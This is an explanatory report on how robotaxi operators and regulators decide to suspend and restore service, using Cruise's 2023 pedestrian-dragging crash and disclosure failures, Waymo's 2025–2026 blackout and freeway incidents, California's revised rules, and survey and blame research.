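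Short interruptions don't seem to do lasting damage to a company with fast growth and loyal customers. Abdelhalim's monthly figures show that Waymo's trips dipped temporarily in June 2025, when it suspended service in Los Angeles during the unrest, but grew by an average of 15% a month over the wider period. Earnest Analytics also found that Waymo's early customers were more likely than Uber's or Lyft's to still be using the service 13 quarters after their first ride.

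Operators probably worry more about delays to expansion than about lost fares. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026), a Reuters story, called the November suspension a setback for a company pushing to expand rapidly. Baidu's shares fell when China froze new permits.

Waymo loses fares when it suspends service, but patients, bus passengers and other drivers bear much of the harm if it keeps running. This encourages operators to wait too long. In the earlier example, which included all the harm from failing to stop, an operator should suspend at a 10% chance that suspension is necessary. If the operator bears only a third of that harm, its own interest is to wait until the chance reaches 25%. Competitors also bear some of the harm, as Pony.ai and WeRide did when the permit freeze applied to them too.

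However, an operator may stay closed too long after a frightening incident, even when its cars would be safer than the alternative. A robotaxi crash makes the news, but nobody blames Waymo if a former passenger is hurt in an Uber. Operators also have the example of Cruise, which never recovered from its suspension after a single crash in 2023.

The two freeway pauses of 2026 give a little evidence on whether stopping voluntarily helps an operator. In May Waymo stopped the day after its cars entered work zones in the Bay Area, and it brought passengers back when it judged the repair was ready. In November the DMV imposed a ban on the same day that Waymo stopped, and the company now has to satisfy the regulator before it can return to California's freeways. Pausing early gave Waymo more control over the restart. It did not earn lasting goodwill, since the DMV cited the May incidents in its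 case for the ban, though the agency objected to the repeated entries rather than the pause.

Waymo would probably have gained by staying off the freeways longer in the summer. The early return brought it a few months of freeway fares, but its cars then came off the freeways again and were still off on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

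## How US regulators impose and lift suspensions: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

An operator that pauses its own service can restart when it thinks the cars are ready, but after a regulator's suspension it has to convince the regulator first. In California, two state agencies can stop a robotaxi service. The federal government and the cities have weaker or narrower powers.

### Who can stop the cars

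The California DMV licenses autonomous driving, with separate permits for testing with a trained person at the wheel, testing without one, and running a regular driverless service (the deployment permit). It can suspend each permit separately, so a company may lose its driverless service and still test with staff aboard.

The California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers and reviews each operator's passenger safety plan. If it withdraws a permit, the operator must stop giving rides but can still run its cars. An operator without the DMV's driverless permits can't run driverless cars, with or without passengers.

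NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order a recall if a manufacturer won't start one, but it doesn't license taxi services. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless services, requires a manufacturer to send the DMV its recall report on the day it files the report with NHTSA. If the recall concerns the driving system, the DMV may immediately suspend the recalled cars for as long as the recall is open.

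Cities can't suspend a fleet. San Francisco asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting Cruise and Waymo expand in the city, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). The commission approved the expansion in August 2023, and the city was still asking it to reverse that decision in October.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

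Cruise had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. A week after the August approval, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

The worst crash in Cruise's history came less than two months later. Koopman (2024) reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigations Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

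At about 9:29 p.m. a woman entered a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets against the signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph and speeding up |
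| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

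She survived with severe injuries. In its announcement of the law firm's findings, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". But Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The car had recorded the Nissan hitting her and then lost track of her.

The dragging was a separate failure. The car mistook the collision for a side impact and began pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition. It had stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, so remote staff had no chance to intervene. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but one of its wheels began to slip against the pedestrian's body, and the software responded to the loss of control by slowing the car to a stop.

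California's current rules call for a system that moves a failing car out of the traffic lanes where practicable. That would have helped the passengers on Wuhan's ring roads, but the car in San Francisco dragged the woman while making this manoeuvre, and it needed to detect what it had hit before moving.

Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote staff to confirm that it can move. A similar check left Waymo's cars stuck at dark traffic signals during the 2025 blackout, when hundreds of them needed answers on the same evening. But collisions with pedestrians are so rare that this check would hardly ever cause a queue.

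### What Cruise knew, and what regulators saw

Cruise (2024) filed the Quinn Emanuel report with the utilities commission. The lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings comes from one side.

Remote staff in Arizona apparently saw the car pulling over within seconds of the crash, and a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. But Cruise's managers spent the night dealing with early news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman and ended before the Cruise car pulled over. At 12:16 a.m. the press team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong.

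A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at the car's data told colleagues in Cruise's incident channel that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. Before Cruise met government officials later that day, more than 100 employees had this information, including some who briefed the officials.

Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Nobody at the first meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA or the DMV mentioned the dragging. According to the lawyers, a poor internet connection probably kept officials at three meetings from seeing the video clearly or in full. Employees said the city's transport agency, police and fire department saw it properly and discussed the dragging, and that NHTSA received a copy within hours. They also said the utilities commission had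 declined an offer to watch it.

By contrast, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the DMV saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of the pullover from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

A forensic review at Cruise could not establish which video its staff had played to the DMV. If the picture froze, Cruise could have started the full video without the officials seeing the end, which might explain why their accounts differ. But Cruise knew its car had dragged someone and could have told the officials so, even if the connection failed.

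Cruise also kept giving journalists an incomplete account after it learned about the dragging. Its leaders told the lawyers they had thought the company owed the press less than it owed regulators.

### From the suspension to the end of Cruise

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise learned of the suspension at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop operating its driverless cars in San Francisco.

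The DMV suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It considered the cars unsafe because the pullover suggested they could not respond properly to a crash with a pedestrian. The California DMV's second *Order of Suspension* (2023) covered the driverless testing permit. The car in the crash had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way.

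Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit and 60 days for the testing permit, and a request would not have delayed either suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit. The company could still test with a safety driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspensions.

Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other city, where the DMV had no authority. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Cruise had already stopped running cars without staff aboard, so the recall did not reduce service.

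Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed other senior leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. The utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

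Three agencies imposed penalties during 2024, all of them over disclosure:

| Date | Agency | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Incomplete information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

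The Quinn Emanuel report found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but the lawyers warned that their review was continuing and that new facts could change the findings. Cruise later admitted, in its agreement with the Justice Department, that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise had returned to some cities with people at the wheel, but it never regained its two California driverless permits. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both.

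### The crash or the silence?

The Quinn Emanuel report calls the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" caused by how Cruise dealt with its regulators. This explanation is probably too simple, because the lawyers did not examine whether the cars were safe and so could not judge whether the DMV would have suspended an equally dangerous operator that had been candid. Koopman agrees that Cruise handled the aftermath badly, but also finds serious faults in the car's design and in the company's response to emergencies.

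The DMV's order supports Koopman's view. Its finding that the cars were unsafe doesn't depend on what Cruise said in any meeting. A car that drags an injured person because it misread a collision could do so again, and every Cruise car with the same software had the same fault.

The incomplete disclosure may have delayed the suspension. The DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full video. If it had seen the full video on 3 October and taken equally long, it would have suspended Cruise on 14 October, ten days earlier than it did. During those ten days, Cruise's driverless cars could have injured someone else in the same way.

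Regulators might also have treated Cruise more leniently if it had been candid. After the fire engine collision, the DMV had only asked it to run a smaller operation. With the facts available on the first day, Cruise could have voluntarily taken its cars off the road, changed the software and asked the DMV to review the fix.

Cruise's silence probably did the most harm to its chances of returning. To recover its permits, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and much of the evidence would come from its own data and engineers. New software could fix the pullover, but after 3 October the DMV would still have good reason to suspect that the company was leaving something out.

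General Motors gave commercial reasons for ending Cruise's robotaxi business 14 months after the crash, and none of this proves that the crash or the concealment was the cause. But General Motors spent those months paying for the business with almost no revenue from it, while Waymo kept growing.

### California's revised rules

In August 2023 the California DMV could only ask Cruise to reduce its operation, but it can now order a company to do so. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some parts applied immediately and others would follow.

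| Rule | Requirement or power | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Limited restrictions | The DMV can limit the number of cars, area, road type, weather or hours, or require staff in the car | On adoption, apparently |
| Emergency hotline | A person who can see the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Keep-out orders | The operator must tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes | 1 July 2026 |
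| Notices of noncompliance | Police can report a traffic violation, and the operator must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if it is urgent | 1 July 2026 |

Under the 30-second rule, San Francisco would have waited at most about 15 minutes in total across its 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout. The operator must also have remote staff who can immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it.

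The keep-out rule might have helped at Grant Avenue that evening, where a Waymo was blocking a fire crew 11 minutes after the city's first message to avoid the area. But the two-minute limit covers only how quickly the company must issue the instruction, not how long the cars take to leave.

Cities also have to set up the system in advance. Once officials give notice that they want to send keep-out orders, the operator has 30 business days to provide the information they need. A city that gave notice on 1 July 2026 might therefore have waited until mid-August, too late for the 4 July fireworks that trapped Waymo's cars in the Presidio.

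The new police notices carry no fine under the rule, unlike most citations given to human drivers, so the ABC7 News headline *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) is slightly misleading. The notices give the DMV a record of violations, which it can use to demand more information or justify a restriction.

Operators must now also file quarterly reports on cars that become immobilised. For commercial fleets, these reports include times and coordinates, which San Francisco could not get for the 1,593 stops in the blackout. The city will benefit only if the DMV shares this data.

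The blackout did not prompt these rules. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the first comment period opened in April 2025 and the second closed on 18 December, two days before the blackout.

Legal and political challenges may change the rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Teamsters union has promised to sue and that some federal and state politicians want to overturn the rules. Federal law may also override some of their vehicle design requirements. Covington adds that the rules let the DMV revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" but do not define the phrase.

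### The freeway order of 11 November 2026

The DMV used the phrase "imminent hazard" against Waymo. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

The length of the investigation therefore matters as much as the danger of each incident. Suppose Waymo's cars had kept entering closed freeway lanes about 1.5 times a week, as they did in the autumn. During a six-week investigation, they would have done so about nine more times. The chance of at least one severe injury would be 37% if one entry in 20 caused one, or 9% if one in 100 did. The rule doesn't give a number for "substantial", so the DMV has to judge.

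The DMV cited the entry by three cars near Burlingame on 5 November, the attempt to pass a police traffic break the next day, and the work-zone entries in May. In *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), a DMV spokesman said the entries had recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". The restriction may have been Waymo's own pause or an earlier DMV measure that neither the agency nor Waymo announced.

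This history mattered because the incidents had caused no collisions. One harmless entry might have been a chance error, but more entries after a recall and a software update showed that the DMV could not rely on Waymo's assurance that it had fixed the problem.

Two of the revised rules let the DMV act immediately on an imminent hazard, one through limited restrictions and the other through suspensions, revocations or restrictions. The first is flawed because it concerns deployment permits but refers to a hazard from "testing". A company might try to use this wording to contest such an order, but the second rule explicitly covers deployment.

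The order took effect on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until the 17th (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). An operator has five days from receiving an immediate order to request a hearing. If Waymo received this one on the 11th, the deadline was the 16th, the day before the order became public. Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, but did not publicly mention a hearing.

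The restriction covers driverless tests on California's freeways as well as passenger rides, according to ABC News. Popa adds that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

The DMV has not published how many clean passages or miles would be enough. The imaginary test fleet of 50 cars would need 67 nights to make the roughly 20,000 clean passages that would rule out October's failure rate. If it had started on 11 November, it would finish in mid-January 2027. A single failure would delay the finish by more than a month.

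When Waymo submits its data, the DMV must lift the restriction if it is satisfied that the company has corrected the deficiencies, but the rule sets no deadline for the decision. The restriction was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

Waymo's freeway recall of 19 November, which seems to cover the whole fleet, gives the DMV much more power than it used in its freeway order. Under the rule on open recalls, the DMV could in principle have stopped all of Waymo's driverless cars in California, but it sensibly let them keep running on city streets, where this defect does not arise.

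### The utilities commission and the blackout

The commission questioned Waymo about the December 2025 blackout, held a conference in January and collected written evidence from the company and the city. It doesn't appear to have published a conclusion about the cause or whether Waymo should have suspended service sooner.

The California Public Utilities Commission's nearest thing to a verdict was a decision about expansion. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, its enforcement division approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Staff were evidently satisfied with what Waymo had told them about riders' safety during disruptions, but the approval doesn't settle how many stalled cars a city should have to tolerate.

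The commission was slow in the Cruise case too. It first requested data three days after the crash, but did not order Cruise to justify itself until 1 December, more than five weeks after the DMV stopped the cars. Its procedures are better suited to establishing what a company did than to stopping a fleet the same evening.

### Full and limited orders compared

| | Cruise, 24 October 2023 | Waymo, 11 November 2026 |
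|---|---|---|
| Driving the DMV stopped | All driverless cars in California | Driverless cars on California's freeways |
| Harm before the order | One severe injury | None reported |
| Time to act | 22 days after the crash, 11 after the full video | 6 days after the Burlingame entry, 177 after the May entries |
| Grounds | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation | Imminent hazard |
| Driving still allowed | Tests with a safety driver | City streets, and freeway tests with staff at the wheel |
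| Route back | Show that the company has corrected the deficiencies | The same |
| Result | Never reinstated | Apparently still in force in early December |

The limited order came sooner after the incident that prompted it, but the law does not explain the difference. Under the revised rules, the DMV can impose either kind of order immediately if there is an imminent hazard. If the danger is less urgent, the DMV must give 30 days' notice, and a company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect.

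A limited order is easier to justify because it does less damage if the regulator is wrong. In the earlier example, a full suspension was worthwhile once the chance that it was necessary exceeded 10%. If closing only the freeways does a twentieth as much damage and removes the same danger, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. The DMV could reasonably close the freeways on evidence too weak to justify stopping half a million rides a week.

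Waymo can also resume suspended service more easily than Cruise could, although the legal test is much the same. Waymo still earns fares and gathers data on city streets while it works on the freeway problem. Cruise could only test with human drivers at the wheel, and each month of waiting made the business harder to justify to its owner.

A limited order would not have dealt with the DMV's second complaint against Cruise, that it had misrepresented safety information. The agency can respond to a problem with freeway work zones by restricting only freeway driving, but misrepresentation casts doubt on all of a company's evidence, including its evidence about city streets. The revised rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresentation, so Waymo could lose its whole deployment permit if it misrepresented how it fixed its freeway problem.

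## How cities and the public judge a suspension

When people say that an operator handled a mass incident badly, they may mean that its cars failed, that it suspended service at the wrong time, or that it hid what happened. An operator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Waymo's cars failed in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, and the company probably withdrew them too late, but it has since published far more about that failure than Baidu has about the Wuhan incident.

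Secrecy can outweigh the failure itself, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests it did for Cruise.

### The San Francisco hearing

Two days after the blackout, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a hearing on both Waymo and the utility, PG&E. SFist (2025) described this as surprising because Mahmood is a startup founder and usually the technology industry's main supporter on the board. Some technology enthusiasts criticised him for calling for the hearing.

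At the hearing on 2 March 2026, most of the criticism was about the failure. Mahmood compared the robotaxis to Cinderella's carriages, which could turn into pumpkins "at the drop of a hat", according to ABC7 San Francisco. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to move Waymo's cars, according to SFCTA. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED the next day that Waymo's support operation was adequate for ordinary days but not for a disaster.

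Melgar also criticised the company's candour, saying she was "disappointed that Waymo had no answers at all". That was a little harsh, because Waymo had by then given the state its totals for cars and stoppages. SFMTA had called this voluntary disclosure valuable, while asking the state to also publish the length and location of each stoppage.

The decision to suspend got much less attention. Waymo's Sam Cooper took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" that evening, but this did not amount to accepting that the cars should have left the streets before 5:55 p.m. SFist had earlier complained about how long the service took to return.

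SFMTA wrote in its filing that the effects of the stranded cars were hard to separate from those of the outage, and that preparing for the next emergency mattered more than attributing each effect precisely. This is a reasonable priority for a city that expects earthquakes, but it means the city has not tried to estimate how much an earlier suspension would have helped.

### The mayor's letter

After the fireworks jam of July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie sent the state a letter asking for new standards rather than a suspension. He wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED. He also supports Representative Mullin's federal bill on hotlines and emergency boundaries, according to GrowSF, a local political advocacy group.

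Lurie's support for the industry gives his criticism weight, but he also had to answer to residents who had spent the holiday in traffic.

### Unions, drivers and defenders

The Teamsters (2026) wanted much more, calling on the California Public Utilities Commission in February 2026 to suspend Waymo's licence indefinitely. The union was responding to a federal investigation into a Waymo that had struck a child, not to the blackout, and its statement also accused technology companies of wanting to replace skilled workers.

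Before the March hearing, ride-hail drivers, Teamsters, city workers and firefighters rallied outside City Hall. The SEIU 1021 article *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city* demanded that robotaxis stay off the road until there were guarantees on safety, transparency, emergency coordination and job protection. Waymo could not meet the last condition just by repairing the faults that the blackout exposed, so for these unions a suspension would be a way to bargain over jobs as well as a safety measure.

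The drivers have an obvious financial stake. One who had worked for Uber and Lyft for 12 years told KTVU that she now drove 12 hours a day to make ends meet and sometimes waited half an hour for a ride. But the drivers' safety complaints have some support in the city's own records, which show a Waymo delaying an ambulance. Quentin Booker, a sanitation driver quoted by the Teamsters (2026), complained that the cars disrupt his rubbish collection route.

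The firefighters' union, whose members don't compete with robotaxis for work, asked for less. Its president, Sam Gebler, told KQED at the time of the hearing that firefighters wanted "to be part of the conversation" and to keep roads open in emergencies. By July he was saying the technology wasn't ready.

Waymo's defenders usually respond to complaints by citing its safety record. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that robotaxis would be the first well-behaved cars on the road, because when a company is given a rule, its cars will obey it. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because a fleet can have a low crash rate and still block ambulances.

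### Passengers in Wuhan

In Wuhan, passengers complained about the lack of help as much as about the stoppage. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a woman named Zhou whose car stopped on an elevated road. She called for a long time before anyone answered, then waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came. Passing traffic police rescued her, but Apollo Go still charged her the full fare. Other residents complained on social media about hotlines they couldn't reach.

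A customer service agent told the news agency that they knew of no widespread malfunction and needed a vehicle number to look into a problem. The agent may not have known, but a customer who had seen the videos would have had good reason to distrust the company.

No survey of Wuhan residents after the stoppage seems to be public, so the city's opinion has to be inferred from a few passengers' accounts. *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation* (2024) is the nearest thing to a baseline. It analyzed posts about Apollo Go on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found divided opinions, with interest concentrated in China's richer regions. But it covered less than the three months usual in such studies, and people who post about robotaxis may not be typical passengers.

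### What surveys can show

Most Americans are wary of robotaxis, according to surveys by Marist Poll, YouGov and the Pew Research Center reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026).

| Survey | Dates | US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | 17–21 July 2025 | 1,542 | Likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi | 56% unlikely, 45% likely |
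| YouGov | 29 August 2025 | 1,002 | Trust in a driverless taxi | 74% little or none, 22% a fair amount or more |
| Bishop | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Comfort with riding in a driverless car | 71% uncomfortable, 23% at least somewhat comfortable |

The first two surveys came before the San Francisco blackout and the third two months after it, but the questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion. Only 5% of Pew's sample had ridden in a driverless car. Of those who had, 40% were very or extremely comfortable with riding in one, compared with 5% of the rest. Riding probably reassures some people, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to try it.

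YouGov also asked about weather, the closest any of these surveys came to asking about a suspension. It found that 29% of respondents would be comfortable riding only in good weather, 11% in any conditions, and 53% not at all. So nearly three quarters of those willing to ride would not want to do so in a storm, and they might not much mind if the operator suspended service during one.

Local polls show a similar reluctance where the service is new. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% of Denver voters who hadn't ridden in a robotaxi were unlikely to try one and 32% were likely to. It also reports that 10% of voters had already ridden in one. The three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all voters. If so, about 64% of those who hadn't ridden were unlikely to try one.

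### San Francisco before and after

San Francisco has polls from before and after the blackout. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports a survey of 802 voters, conducted from 10 to 20 July 2025, that asked whether they supported or opposed letting driverless vehicles operate and carry passengers in the city. About 67% were in favour and 29% against, compared with 44% and 51% in September 2023. Cruise's crash, suspension and closure all happened between the 2023 and 2025 polls. They evidently did no lasting damage to support for robotaxis in general, though support could have dropped briefly between the polls.

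The *Chronicle* polled 1,077 registered voters and published the results about a month after Waymo's flood recall of May 2026. According to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

Support may not have fallen from 67% in 2025 to 42% in 2026, because GrowSF's 2025 question had no "mixed" answer and the 2026 question did. Among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls, but that match may be a coincidence. Someone who "somewhat supported" robotaxis in 2025 could have chosen "mixed" in 2026 without changing their mind, or because the blackout had made them less supportive.

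GrowSF ran another survey from 8 to 19 July 2026, just after the fireworks jam, but its *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026) contains no robotaxi question to compare with the one from 2025.

National figures suggest that fatal crashes can change public opinion. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to American Automobile Association polls cited in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021). Shariff and colleagues attribute the rise at least partly to fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. However, a confidence index from the research firm J.D. Power has been flat for two years, according to *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026). Stalled cars in one city may not have frightened people elsewhere.

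### Do riders come back?

Riders kept using Waymo after the blackout. Its weekly rides in California were higher in April 2026, four months later, than in the summer, when the first freeway pause reduced them. Weekly rides then rose 24% in September as freeway trips returned.

A longer lull followed Cruise's suspension in 2023. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that driverless taxis carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, and nearly five million a month by September 2025. The early figures may reflect the size of Waymo's fleet and service area more than any fear left over from Cruise.

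Ride counts are a poor measure of trust when cars are scarce. Suppose 10,000 people a day want a robotaxi and the fleet can carry 8,000. If an incident drives away 1,500 of those people, the fleet still carries 8,000 of the remaining 8,500, and the only sign of the loss is a shorter wait. Waiting times and the share of past customers who return would show more, but Waymo has not published them for the weeks around the blackout. There is no public count of rides in Wuhan since the service restarted.

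A better test would compare Waymo's rides in San Francisco with those in Los Angeles before and after 20 December, but it would still measure the combined effect of the stalled cars, the suspension and the publicity. No study appears to separate the effect of a suspension from that of the incident that caused it.

### How much safer do people want robotaxis to be?

Bryan Reimer told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, and he wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Taken literally, one order of magnitude means 90% fewer crashes, and two mean 99% fewer. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, which exceeds the 90% reduction, but only 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

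Shariff and colleagues found that people expect a high level of safety from self-driving cars. In the first of three studies, they asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car, or a human Uber or Lyft driver, would have to be for them to accept a ride. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer. But people were demanding about human drivers too, and were clearly more reluctant to ride with machines only at the higher levels of safety.

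One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. In the third study, with 1,925 online participants, Shariff and colleagues told half of them about this bias. Those people then rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

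People in these studies answered questions about imaginary rides, and the third study dates from May 2018, when few people could take a real one. Waymo now provides half a million rides a week, so many people have decided its cars are safe enough for them.

The argument against Reimer's standard is that waiting leads to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which estimated that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years.

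An example with invented numbers shows why waiting for safer cars does so much harm. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes a year on certain trips, and today's robotaxis would cause 20. Waiting five years for cars that would cause only one a year means 400 extra crashes. The better cars would then prevent 19 more crashes a year than today's, so they would need about 21 years to make up for the delay, even if today's cars never improved.

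Reimer could reply that the cars save lives only if people ride in them. Shariff and colleagues accept part of this, warning that early accidents could create a reluctance that is hard to overcome. So a high standard makes some sense as a forecast of what the public will tolerate, but it does harm as a rule for deciding when cars may carry people who already want to ride.

Reimer also wants companies to be more open about the limits of their cars and the remote staff who assist them. This openness would cause no deaths, and passengers who knew that a car might need human help would be less surprised when it stopped and waited.

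### Blame for crashes, not for suspensions

Psychologists have mostly studied blame by having people read about crashes that differ only in who was driving. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two such studies, one in which 198 people each read six stories and another in which 317 others each read five. Participants in both studies blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, although in the second study the difference was inconclusive for simple situations.

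The second group also blamed both kinds of driver most for mistakes in simple situations (an average of 73 out of 100), less in novel ones (61) and least in complex ones (47). If the same pattern holds for stalled cars, blame for the stalls during the blackout would depend on whether people see a dead traffic light as a simple problem or a novel one. Many had just watched human drivers get across, which may have made it seem simple.

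Trial judges show the same tendency. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 American trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an identical accident. They also treated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

The bias can reverse when a human shares the driving. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a main driver made an error and a second driver failed to correct it. Participants gave a machine main driver a blame score of 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when the backup was another machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed humans and machines about equally. However, a later study, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*,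 found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human.

The shared-driving result probably doesn't apply to robotaxis, because Waymo's remote staff advise the car without driving it. They also work on the company's behalf, so shifting blame from the software to the staff would leave the company just as responsible.

None of these experiments covered a suspension, or even a car that blocks a street without hitting anyone. The results suggest that the public may judge a robotaxi's mistakes harshly, but they don't show whether people would credit the operator for stopping early, resent the cancelled rides, or take the suspension as proof that the cars were dangerous.

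A similar experiment could test how the operator's decision to suspend service and its candour afterwards affect public judgment. Everyone would read about the same blackout and the same number of blocked ambulances. In different versions, the operator would suspend service at 3 p.m., at 6 p.m. or not at all, and would afterwards either publish a full timeline or refuse to. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the decision or the candour. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a five-point difference between two versions takes about 390 readers for each, or some 2,350 for all six. Shariff and colleagues used nearly twice as many people in their three studies.
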